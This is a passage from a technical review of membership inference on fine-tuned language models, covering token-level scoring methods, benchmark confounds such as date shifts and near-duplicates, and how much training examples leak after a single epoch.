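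Ilić and colleagues found a larger benefit from using the difference in loss from the base model, which had an average AUC of 0.78 across their nine main tests, compared with 0.65 for raw loss. But its true positive rate at a strict threshold was often poor. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its AUC was 0.81, but it identified only 5.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with the roughly 14% expected if the scores had been normally distributed.

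Averaging over the whole text probably explains much of this shortfall. Chen and colleagues examined 10 million tokens and found that about 1.8% of the changes in members' token losses were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. The largest improvements were on words like the clinic's "MTX", which the model learns from the whole dataset, and were about equally common in members and non-members. A held-back note with several such words can show a bigger average fall in loss than a member.

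### Looking at individual tokens

Several newer scores keep the base model but change how they combine the tokens. Ilić and colleagues use only the *error positions*, the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess is still wrong. As the previous section explained, a training step pushes hardest on badly predicted tokens. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-probability of the correct token under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the base model. Their method, EZ-MIA, adds up the rises and the falls separately and divides one by the other:

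$$\text{EZ}(x) = \frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-\delta_t,0)}$$

where $E$ is the set of error positions. Suppose a training note has four of them, with changes of +0.5, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.3. The rises add up to 0.9 and the falls to 0.3, so the score is 3. A held-back note with changes of +0.4, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.2 scores 1. Multiplying every change by ten leaves both scores the same, so a note full of volatile rare words gets no automatic advantage.

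The choice of positions matters more than the ratio. In a preliminary test, the ratio had an AUC of 0.895 on error positions and 0.797 on positions the model got right. Counting the share of error positions where the probability rose did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.904.

The remaining errors are related to text length. In a test with texts of varying length, the non-members that the score wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short text has few error positions, so one or two chance increases in probability can dominate the ratio. The members that the score missed were longer than average, and the fine-tuned model typically predicted them worse at their error positions than the base model did. This doesn't fit well with the method's assumption that training on a text never lowers the probability of its own tokens. The assumption is reasonable for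 the text's own update, but thousands of other updates can outweigh that update's effect.

Chen and colleagues deal with the extreme tokens by counting votes. They slide a window of $w$ tokens along a text of $n$ tokens, and each window votes "member" if the fine-tuned model's total loss inside it is lower than the base model's. If $\Delta_j$ is the base model's loss on token $j$ minus the fine-tuned model's, the share of votes is

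$$T_w(x) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\Delta_j > 0\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final score averages this over ten window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens.

Votes can work better than averages because one large change can dominate an average. Suppose a held-back note has ten windows. One contains "MTX" and improves by 6.0, and the other nine get worse by 0.1 each. The average change is an improvement of 0.51, but only one window in ten votes "member". A training note that improves by 0.1 in every window has a lower average improvement, but all ten windows vote "member". In the experiment, replacing the votes with magnitudes cut the AUC from 0.837 to 0.705.

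Windows of three or four tokens worked best on their own. The extreme changes were scattered almost at random through the texts, in members and non-members alike, which suggests that the method does not work by finding memorised phrases. Short windows more likely help by averaging out some of the noise while still leaving hundreds of votes. The method therefore needs long texts. Its AUC was 0.61 on the first 64 tokens of each text and 0.83 on the first 512.

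Chen and colleagues also found that members and non-members differed most visibly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted *worse* than the base model did. They suggest that raising the probability of the dataset's common terms lowers the probability of other tokens, and that training on a text partly protects its tokens from this drop. If so, falls in the EZ ratio are as informative as rises.

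The hard-token score of Jawad and colleagues, HT-MIA, is simpler. It takes the $K$ tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities and counts how many of them the base model rated lower still:

$$S_{\text{HT}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta) > p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta_0)\big]$$

where $H$ is the set of those tokens. In one pair of clinical notes that they examine closely, the probability had risen for about 91% of the hard tokens in the member and 70% in the non-member. The score beat the ratio of losses on clinical notes and Wikipedia text, but lost to it on film reviews, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.974 on Qwen-3-0.6B. They think that short, formulaic reviews change more uniformly, in which case throwing away most of the tokens only loses information.

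### Measuring how much is left to learn

In-context probing instead relies on the observation that a model has less to gain from training on a text again than from training on a new one. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports a direct check in which a model, after two epochs on medical questions and answers, trained a little further on a mixture of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members.

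An observer who can only query the model can't run extra training, so the method uses a prompt as a substitute. It places an example in front of the question and measures how much this raises the probability of the answer. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, and a set of possible examples $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

$$S_{\text{ICP}}(q,a) = \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\big[\log p(a\mid q;\theta)-\log p(a\mid c,q;\theta)\big]$$

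A score close to zero means that even the most helpful example hardly improved the prediction, which suggests membership. The examples can be similar texts from public data or altered versions of the question and answer under test. This method does not require a base model.

The prompt only roughly approximates training. Across individual texts, the improvement from the prompt and the improvement from a real training step had a rank correlation of 0.55. The calibration problem may also return. If the example is a copy of the answer with some words masked, the model can copy the rest, and the texts with the highest initial loss can improve the most. But the score must reflect more than initial loss, because its AUC on the medical questions was 0.942, compared with 0.770 for raw loss.

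### Comparing the results

The table lists each method alongside a simple loss comparison with the base model in the same experiment. The last two columns give the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Source | Model and fine-tuning data | Epochs | New score | Loss against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 3 | 66.3% | 5.2% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Llama-2-7B with LoRA, news | 3 | 46.7% | 3.8% |
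| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, synthetic lessons | 3 | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Qwen-3-0.6B, clinical notes | not given | 38.4% | 28.4% |
| *In-Context Probing* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medical questions | 2 | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| *In-Context Probing* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, news summaries | 2 | 51.8% | 35.4% |

LoRA freezes the base model and trains small additions to its weight matrices, which usually reduces exposure. All the stated epoch counts are above one, so these figures probably overstate the exposure from a single epoch.

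Readers can't use the rows to rank the new methods against each other, because the models, data and training settings all differ. On GPT-2, for example, Chen and colleagues got an AUC of 0.505, about what guessing would give, and attributed this to small models memorising little. Ilić and colleagues got 0.98 on GPT-2 with different data and much shorter texts, so small size alone can't explain the low score.

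A method's best result can also be a poor predictor of its performance on other data. Ilić and colleagues tested their method on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The AUC was high, at 0.886, but the score identified only 3.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

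## When a test detects a difference in data and not membership

If members and non-members differ in, say, topic, date or format, a score can have a high AUC even if it detects no trace of training. Such differences inflated many published results on pretrained models, and they can do the same in fine-tuning studies.

### A rule that ignores the model

Suppose the clinic fine-tuned its model on notes from 2023, and an observer compares those notes with others from 2024. The observer calls a note a non-member if it mentions 2024 and a member otherwise. Of 100 training notes, 5 mention 2024 because they list a follow-up visit in January. Of 100 comparison notes, 80 do.

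Of the 10,000 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, the rule ranks the member higher in 95 × 80 = 7,600 and the non-member higher in 5 × 20 = 100. The other 2,300 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 0.875, which would be the same if the clinic had never trained a model.

A real membership score can detect the same difference indirectly. Suppose the clinic switched to a new note template in January 2024. Fine-tuning on the 2023 notes teaches the model the old template, which lowers the loss by 0.50 on any note from 2023, including those the clinic held back, but by only 0.20 on notes from 2024. Training on a particular note lowers its loss by a further 0.07. If the non-members are all from 2024, an observer who subtracts the base model's loss finds an average fall of 0.57 for members and 0.20 for non-members. Of that 0.37 gap, 0.30 comes from the change of template.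 If the falls have a spread of 0.1, the AUC is above 0.99. It would be 0.69 if the non-members were held-back notes from 2023.

In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues deliberately produced an error of this kind. They fine-tuned the small model Pythia-70M on half of a collection of press statement titles from the Biden White House. With the same model and members, the loss test had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, and about 0.6 when they were the other half of the Biden titles.

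### How the error spread

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" (2023) introduced the Min-K% score and WikiMIA, a benchmark for testing released models whose training data the researchers hadn't chosen. WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members, so it could serve for any model trained between those dates. The paper reported an AUC of 0.74 on Meta's LLaMA-30B, and 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-3 on BookMIA, a companion benchmark of book excerpts.

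Newer methods scored higher still. In *RECALL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) put known non-members in front of a text and measured how much this changed the text's log-probability. Their method's AUC on WikiMIA averaged about 0.90, compared with about 0.75 for the next best method. But on MIMIR, a benchmark that draws members and non-members from a random split of the Pile, a large public text collection, the same method averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on model size.

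Duan and colleagues, who built MIMIR, showed how much dates could affect a test's result. They replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, while the members came from before March 2020. For a 12-billion-parameter model, this raised the AUC of a reference-model test from 0.58 to 0.80.

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked the benchmarks with a *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses word counts but ignores word order. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, without using a language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. The most useful words on WikiMIA were mostly years. On BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were formatted differently in the two groups of books.

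*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) calls such tests *blind*. Blind tests beat the best published attack on all eight datasets in the paper, though sometimes only narrowly. The table shows true positive rates on four of them. Gutenberg is a library of free e-books, and arXiv is a website for research papers.

| Members | Non-members | False positive rate | Best published attack | Blind test |
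|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017 (WikiMIA) | Events from 2023 onwards | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Old books added to Gutenberg before February 2019 | Old books added later | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| All arXiv papers before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, a rule much like the one in the clinic example identified 52.3% of members by checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023. The Gutenberg result is more surprising, because that dataset restricts both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the text it adds to the front of its books, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html".

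Das and colleagues had to rebuild the last three datasets, which weren't public, so the difference between 2.7% and 2.5% means little. Still, even a one-month gap produces detectable differences in the text. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline fell that month.

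A successful blind test shows that the benchmark can't separate membership from dates. The attack may still detect membership, since a score could respond to both. Random splits provide more direct evidence. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven scores on a 6.9-billion-parameter model using MIMIR's data, excluding computer code, and found AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. Several of those scores had looked strong on WikiMIA.

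The critique didn't end the practice. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested more recent text and image benchmarks and found severe shifts in most of them.

### Randomising before training

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random, before training, which texts the model will see. Even and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which the treatment is inclusion in the training set. Random selection balances the dates and templates across the two groups, along with differences that nobody thought to check. A comparison put together after training is like an observational study, in which the patients who took a drug may have differed from the others beforehand.

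Randomising is easy in a fine-tuning study because the experimenter chooses the training set. The clinic could shuffle its 4,000 notes, train on 2,000 and hold back the rest. The random split also makes both halves equally likely to contain texts the base model saw in pretraining. The shift between pretraining and fine-tuning data remains, but it is the same for both halves.

Researchers who study a released pretrained model usually can't randomly hold out some of its training data for comparison. The developer has already chosen the data and may not have published it or set aside a random sample, and training another large model costs too much. Fine-tuning experiments can't fully replace tests on pretrained models, because results from a small fine-tuning dataset may not hold for pretraining.

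A few developers publish their training data, and sometimes the order in which the model saw it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses that order to recover a random split after training. It takes a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and treats texts the model had already seen as members and texts scheduled for later as non-members. Because the developer had shuffled the order, the two groups should differ only by chance. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the blind tests had AUCs of about 0.50, and the six membership scores tested had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

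Processing data after a random split can introduce differences between members and non-members. For one version of their models, Pythia's developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. Repeated documents are therefore more common among the non-members, and a blind test could use that difference to tell the two groups apart. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids the problem.

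Researchers can also plant random sequences in the training data and generate more from the same source as non-members. This controls the wording of both groups, makes accidental copies elsewhere in the data unlikely, and lets them decide how often each sequence appears. Meeus and colleagues used synthetic sequences planted in the pretraining data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A test that compared the model's loss with another model's had an AUC of 0.70 for sequences repeated 1,000 times and 0.54 for those repeated ten times. A bag-of-words classifier also reached 0.54, so the result for ten repetitions isn't evidence of membership. Planted sequences are less predictable than ordinary text, which tends to make them easier to detect, so they may overstate the risk to a typical note.

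### Correcting the comparison afterwards

If nobody randomised which examples went into the training data, a researcher can look for non-members that resemble the members. Meeus and colleagues used arXiv papers from the months just before and just after a model's training cutoff. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for an earlier collection that covered a wider range of dates. The method requires a known cutoff date and a source that publishes a lot of text every month. It also controls only for differences that develop slowly, as the "GPT-4" example shows.

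Even and colleagues instead reweight the non-members. They train a classifier to estimate, from the text alone, the probability $\pi(x)$ that a text is a member, and give each non-member the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

A held-back note that looks 75% likely to be a member gets a weight of 3, and one that looks 10% likely gets about 0.11. The non-members that most resemble the training data therefore count most. In the White House experiment, this correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with a random split.

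But the weights can help only if some non-members resemble the members. If every note from 2024 used the new template and every note from 2023 used the old one, no weighting could separate the effect of the template from the effect of training.

Reporting a blind baseline beside every attack takes little work, and it can also confirm that a random split in a fine-tuning study worked. However, the baseline doesn't correct for the differences it detects. A bag-of-words AUC near 0.5 rules out obvious differences in vocabulary, but a classifier that considers word order might still find others. If the blind baseline's AUC is 0.99, an attack has almost no room to improve on it, even if the model leaks a great deal.

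### OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training data for all three stages: pretraining, a shorter mid-training stage on selected high-quality data, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The benchmark covers nine kinds of data, including web pages, code, research papers and mathematics problems.

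For each kind, they begin with non-members from the same source as the training data. They reject any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appear in the training data, which leaves texts with an average overlap of about 5%. They then search the training data for a set of members with similar word frequencies, the same number of texts and almost the same total length. Where dates are available, they match those too. If the training data includes only texts above a quality threshold, they take members from just above it and non-members from just below.

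A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of data. Shi and colleagues then tested 15 scores that need no labelled examples on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found an average AUC of 0.58. The simple zlib correction from 2021 did best, at 0.68, while Min-K%++ reached only 0.56.

Most of the apparent difference between training stages comes from three sets of curated mathematics problems. The zlib score averaged 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. Across the more effective attacks, the average AUC was 0.86 on the three mathematics sets and 0.59 on everything else. Without those sets, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55.

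None of the 15 scores compares the model with a checkpoint from before the stage under test, so the low figure for post-training is weak evidence about what an observer with the base model could detect. The matching may also be flawed. Members can't pass the overlap filter applied to non-members, because all of their sequences are in the training data. They may therefore contain more stock phrases than the non-members, and a classifier that ignores word order could miss this difference.

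Shi and colleagues made a deliberately shifted version in which they kept the non-members but chose the members at random from the training data, matching only the number and total length of the texts. This version covers seven of the nine kinds of data, because the random members were already similar to the non-members in the other two. The AUC of every score they tested changed significantly on at least three of the seven. The largest change in AUC for each score ranged from 0.09 to 0.42.

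The shift could make an attack look better or worse. On mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of the loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. This could happen if the randomly chosen members were more repetitive. Repetition makes a text easier to predict, which helps the loss test, but it can reduce the text's compressed size proportionally more than its loss, which lowers the AUC of the zlib score. A result from a shifted benchmark therefore can't serve as an upper limit on the leak.

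### Near-duplicates among the non-members

A random split can also make a real signal look weak. Doctors often copy the note from a patient's last visit and change a few words. If one version is in the training half and the other is in the held-back half, training on the first also lowers the loss on the second. Suppose it lowers the loss by an extra 0.07 on the member and 0.06 on its near-copy. If the spread is 0.1 and every member has a near-copy among the non-members, the AUC is only 0.53, even though the model has learned a lot about those patients.

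Duan and colleagues found that an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, compared with 76.9% for code from GitHub. When they kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of the loss test rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on Wikipedia and from 0.51 to 0.78 on medical papers.

The filter keeps the non-members least like the training data, which creates a shift of its own. The rise after filtering therefore doesn't prove that the overlap had been hiding the signal. Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier reached 0.58 on the filtered Wikipedia articles and 0.78 on the filtered medical papers, so the shift could explain the entire rise on medical papers. Removing only non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences left the blind AUC near 0.5 on everything except code, but much of the overlap remained.

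A near-duplicate can also lead an auditor to make a false accusation. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LiRA on news articles, with the false positive rate set at 1% on texts that were absent from the training data and had no near-duplicate there. When an article was absent but a near-duplicate was present, LiRA classified it as a member 99.7% of the time. The exact wording left some additional trace in language models, but a positive result mainly showed that the model had trained on some version of the article.

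Artificially altered copies of training texts gave the opposite result. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and set each test's threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary non-members as members. The loss test flagged only 2% to 3% of the altered texts, and the reference-model test flagged 4% to 8%. The substitutions probably raised the loss by making the texts read less naturally. The pretrained models also had little membership signal to begin with.

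These results make it harder to say what a member is. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) proposes counting any text within a chosen distance of a training text as a member, where a distance of zero means the usual exact match. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) also treats near-duplicates as members, because the model has seen their content. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that, in practice, most definitions rely on shared passages. OpenAI looked for shared 50-character strings for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared eight-token sequences for Llama 3.

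The right definition of membership depends on what the observer wants to know. A publisher trying to prove that a company trained on a whole book needs to rule out the possibility that the model learned the text from quotations on other websites. A patient has reason to object to training on any version of their note. If the clinic splits its data by note, many held-back notes will come from patients who are also in the training half, and the test will measure only the effect of training on one note's wording and details. To find out whether an observer could tell that a patient's records were used at all, the clinic should randomise by patient and keep all of each person's notes in the same half.

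## What experiments find after a single pass

Zhang and colleagues write, "Even one-epoch fine-tuning results in significant leakage." They mainly propose a defence, but first they measure the leak. They fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-6.9B on seven parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia articles, research papers, computer code and mathematics problems. On each part they ran nine existing tests, including a bag-of-words classifier, and an ensemble that combines the scores of several tests.

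Before fine-tuning, most of the tests did little better than guessing. After three epochs, the loss test had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89 on six of the seven parts and 0.65 on mathematics. Comparing the loss with a reference model's raised the mathematics AUC to 0.77, so the loss test had missed some of the leak there. Min-K% did not exceed 0.67 on any part, so an auditor who relied on it would have judged the model much safer.

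Zhang and colleagues report the one-epoch results only in a graph, which plots the AUC after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 epochs for mathematics, web pages and Wikipedia. They describe the rise after one epoch as "a significant boost". Since the AUC grew with the number of epochs, the one-epoch value for the loss test on Wikipedia should lie between 0.5 and the three-epoch value of 0.85.

Differences between the member and non-member data explain little of this. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58 on six parts and found a large difference only on GitHub code, where its AUC was 0.71. Its result shouldn't depend on the language model, yet when Zhang and colleagues repeated the study on Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.70 on GitHub for the pretrained model and 0.65 for the fine-tuned one. A difference of 0.05 between two tests in this study may therefore be noise.

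The Llama experiment used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each kind of text. After three epochs, the loss test had nearly the same AUC on web pages (0.89) as on posts from the forum Hacker News (0.90). But at a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 13% of member web pages and 43% of member Hacker News posts.

### Earlier exposure and the length of the run

Pythia's developers pretrained it on the Pile, which may have included the fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues say only that their fine-tuning data is "not necessarily disjoint" from the pretraining data. They followed the split in MIMIR, where the members come from Pythia's training data and the non-members from data its developers held out. If they fine-tuned on those members, Pythia had trained on each one at least twice by the end of one epoch and had never trained on the non-members.

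This can't explain the whole rise in AUC, because the same tests performed close to chance before fine-tuning. But it means the experiment doesn't show the effect of a single presentation of a text that is completely new to the model.

Zhang and colleagues report that they kept the learning-rate schedule and the total number of steps the same while they varied the number of epochs, but with a fixed dataset and batch size, nine epochs take nine times as many steps as one. Either they changed the dataset or the batch size, or they saved checkpoints during one long run. In a long run, the learning rate would probably still be high after the first epoch, whereas a developer who planned a single epoch would usually have lowered it by then. The one-epoch checkpoint could then leak more than a model trained for only one epoch.

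In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues pretrained small models on a fixed total number of tokens, so a run with more epochs had a smaller dataset. Their results give some idea of how much the planned number of epochs matters. After the first epoch, the AUC of the likelihood-ratio attack was 0.620 in a one-epoch run, 0.628 in a two-epoch run and 0.573 in a ten-epoch run. The second epoch of the two-epoch run made members easier to detect on average, raising the AUC to 0.744, but it didn't improve the true positive rate at very low false positive rates.

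### Leakage epoch by epoch

Ilić and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on news articles with full fine-tuning and applied their error-position score after each epoch. The AUC was 0.895 after the first epoch and 0.957 after the third. At a false positive rate of 1%, the score correctly identified 54.1% of members (texts in the training set) after one epoch and 90.2% after three. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the one-epoch rates correspond to 541 members correctly identified and about ten non-members wrongly flagged.

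They also found that the AUC rose with the gap between training loss and test loss. They note that three checkpoints are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with the calculation that average exposure, measured in loss, equals the generalisation error.

The leak after one epoch can also be small. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tables converted to text. They removed duplicate tables, trained on half of the rest and held back the other half. After one epoch, Min-K%++ had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on the model and the tables. The average AUC over all 20 combinations was 0.60 after one epoch, 0.73 after two and 0.83 after three.

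These figures are probably low because German and colleagues trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen base model, and because none of their tests compared the fine-tuned model with its base model. But even a weak test came close to perfect on some of the tables by the third epoch, so much of the difference between one epoch and three must come from repeating the examples.

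Jun and No fine-tuned the diffusion language model LLaDA on six kinds of text and found almost no leak after one epoch, when no test had an average AUC above 0.53. After two epochs, their own method reached 0.73.

In the first epoch, the average loss on non-members fell by only 0.002 from the base model's value, compared with 0.027 by the end of the second. This suggests that the model had learned very little about the new data after one pass, so it had little to leak. Diffusion training may have contributed, since each pass over an example trains the model only on the tokens that were masked.

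The table shows how much the AUC after one epoch varies between these experiments. The tests differ as well as the models and data.

| Source | Model and fine-tuning data | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, news | 0.895 | – | 0.957 |
| German and colleagues | Mistral 7B with QLoRA, small Wikipedia tables | 0.697 | 0.884 | 0.977 |
| German and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B with QLoRA, US census records | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.677 |
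| Jun and No | LLaDA, six kinds of text | 0.526 | 0.732 | – |

The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk of exposing training examples. A developer can avoid that risk in a single pass by changing the model very little, but then the model also learns little from the data.

The same trade-off appears in robotics. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, by measuring how closely the model's actions matched recorded demonstrations. The test's AUC was 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robot completed 60% of its tasks after 1,000 steps and about 70% later, so stopping early would have reduced the leak but left the robot less capable. The experiment counted steps instead of epochs, and the first 1,000 may have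 included repeated examples.

Each further epoch can also add less exposure than the one before. In *Win-k* (2025), AUC rose sharply after the first and second epochs of training Pythia-160M on news articles, but much less after the third.

### Recognition and recall after one presentation

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that avoids prior exposure by using 6,007 sentences from blog posts published between April and October 2022, too late to be in the tested models' training data. Orhan drew 600 sentences at random for training and another 600 as *foils*, the unseen sentences used for comparison. The 19 models had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families, including GPT-2.

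After training each model on the 600 sentences, Orhan paired each sentence with a foil and counted the model as correct if it gave the training sentence the lower loss. With randomly chosen foils, this accuracy estimates the loss test's AUC. Almost every model was very accurate after one presentation, and all were nearly perfect after two or three. The models scored much higher than the people in a similar 1967 experiment, who had also seen 600 sentences once.

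Orhan then made the comparison harder by using foils that either paraphrased the training sentences or differed from them by one word, such as "duty" for "obligation". Accuracy fell a little but stayed very high, which suggests that the models had learned the wording as well as the topic. This result is harder to interpret than that of the basic test, though, because another language model wrote the altered sentences, and the original word may have been the more natural choice even before training.

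In other versions of the experiment, Orhan trained the models on sequences of random words. When the foils were also random sequences, the models could still tell the two groups apart after one presentation. This comparison is clean because both groups came from the same random process. When the foils were ordinary sentences, the result was harder to interpret. Surprisingly, one epoch reversed the models' usual preference for ordinary sentences, but a model could pass this test by learning that random words had become common, without remembering any one sequence. The losses partly support this explanation, since training also made ordinary sentences *less* likely.

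In the basic test, by contrast, training the model that Orhan examined lowered its loss on the training sentences and left its loss on the foils unchanged. Almost all of the drop therefore reflected membership in the training set. Blog sentences on many topics probably have little in common for a model to learn, whereas a clinic's notes share abbreviations and a house style.

Orhan also tuned the learning rate and batch size for the best performance on the memory tests, in about 20,000 runs altogether. The accuracy therefore shows how much a model can retain from one presentation under good conditions, and it could retain much less in an ordinary fine-tuning run. Still, many learning rates gave similar results if the batch size changed to match.

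Recall took more presentations. Orhan gave each model the first half of a training sentence and had it generate the rest, always choosing the most probable next token. After one presentation, no model was close to perfect. After two, the best models, mostly the larger ones, recalled ordinary sentences very well but were still near chance on random words. After three, most models were almost perfect on ordinary sentences.

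A few sentences were reproduced perfectly after appearing once in training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, these sentences were shorter than average, but their loss before training was no different from that of the other sentences. An auditor therefore could not have identified them beforehand by looking for text with unusually low or high loss.

Orhan repeated the experiments on a copy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that had received only 0.04% of the usual pretraining, and the results were much the same. Recognising a sentence after one presentation doesn't seem to require long pretraining.

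### How quickly later training erases the trace

In a one-epoch run, the model trains on many other examples after a given note. Orhan measured how later training interferes with recall by training GPT-J on the 600 sentences for three epochs and then on news text. Recall fell steeply over the first ten or so updates and more slowly afterwards. Recall of ordinary sentences was still above chance after 100,000 updates, while recall of random words and random strings had fallen to chance after about ten.

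GPT-J could still distinguish the random word sequences it had trained on from new ones long after it could no longer recall them. It did worse at distinguishing random words from ordinary sentences, presumably because training on the news text was making ordinary sentences more likely again.

The models in these experiments are now old, and Orhan tested retention only after three presentations. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) covered single presentations in a larger experiment on a more recent model, described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a late part of pretraining with 50 billion tokens. They made 7,814 pairs of texts, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one text from each pair, chosen by coin flip. OLMo's developers had released a model from the same stage with the same data order, which served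 as an almost exact copy trained without the inserted texts.

For 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted text was new to the model and appeared only once. Insertion raised that text's average log-probability per token by 0.022 more than its partner's. Comparing losses, with the copy as the reference model, gave an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text raised that share to 16.5%. Tests without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing.

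What the model learned from other papers hid much of the evidence of membership. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.042 per token from training on other papers, almost twice the extra gain an inserted paper got from being trained on directly. Improvement alone was therefore weak evidence that a paper had been in the training data.

The effect of a text on the model also faded during the run. Texts from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their largest measured effect by the end. Early texts were still not much less exposed than late ones in the final model. The effect of a late text had less time to fade, but it was also smaller to begin with because the learning rate fell steadily to zero.

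The clinic's epoch takes only 500 updates, which leaves the model far less time to forget the first notes. The comparison is rough because the clinic's notes would resemble one another more than texts in a general collection do, so later notes could interfere more with earlier ones or reinforce them.

More recent work on how models learn facts also suggests that a model can still recognize a fact it can no longer recall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one fact and then on ten others. Even after the model had stopped answering questions about the original fact, it could still assign the statement of that fact a higher probability than before training. Training on varied examples of each later fact, instead of a repeated statement, increased retention of the original fact by 37.6 percentage points. These models saw each fact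 more than once, so the experiment provides little evidence about how strong a trace one presentation leaves.

A model can also regain the ability to reproduce an example it seemed to have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses an attacker could extract during training. The set kept changing, and some addresses that had dropped out became extractable again after the model trained on text with overlapping words. A failed extraction attempt during training is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer retains the example.

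### Steps in the training loss

Developers sometimes see signs of this learning in their own loss curves. Howard and Whitaker took sudden drops in loss at the start of each epoch as evidence that their model recognised questions it had trained on once. The drops appear at that point because training software computes the loss on each batch just before updating on it. Throughout the first epoch, the recorded loss is therefore for text the model hasn't yet trained on. The second epoch is the first time the loss is measured on examples the model has already trained on.

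In a companion report, Whitaker describes a replication on Llama-2-7B, using LoRA and a dataset of programming instructions. At the end of the first epoch, the training and validation losses were about equal, as they should be if both measure performance on unseen text. Whitaker also compares three epochs over 5,000 examples with one epoch over 15,000, at a constant learning rate. Both runs had the same number of updates, but only the run that repeated its data had sudden drops in loss.

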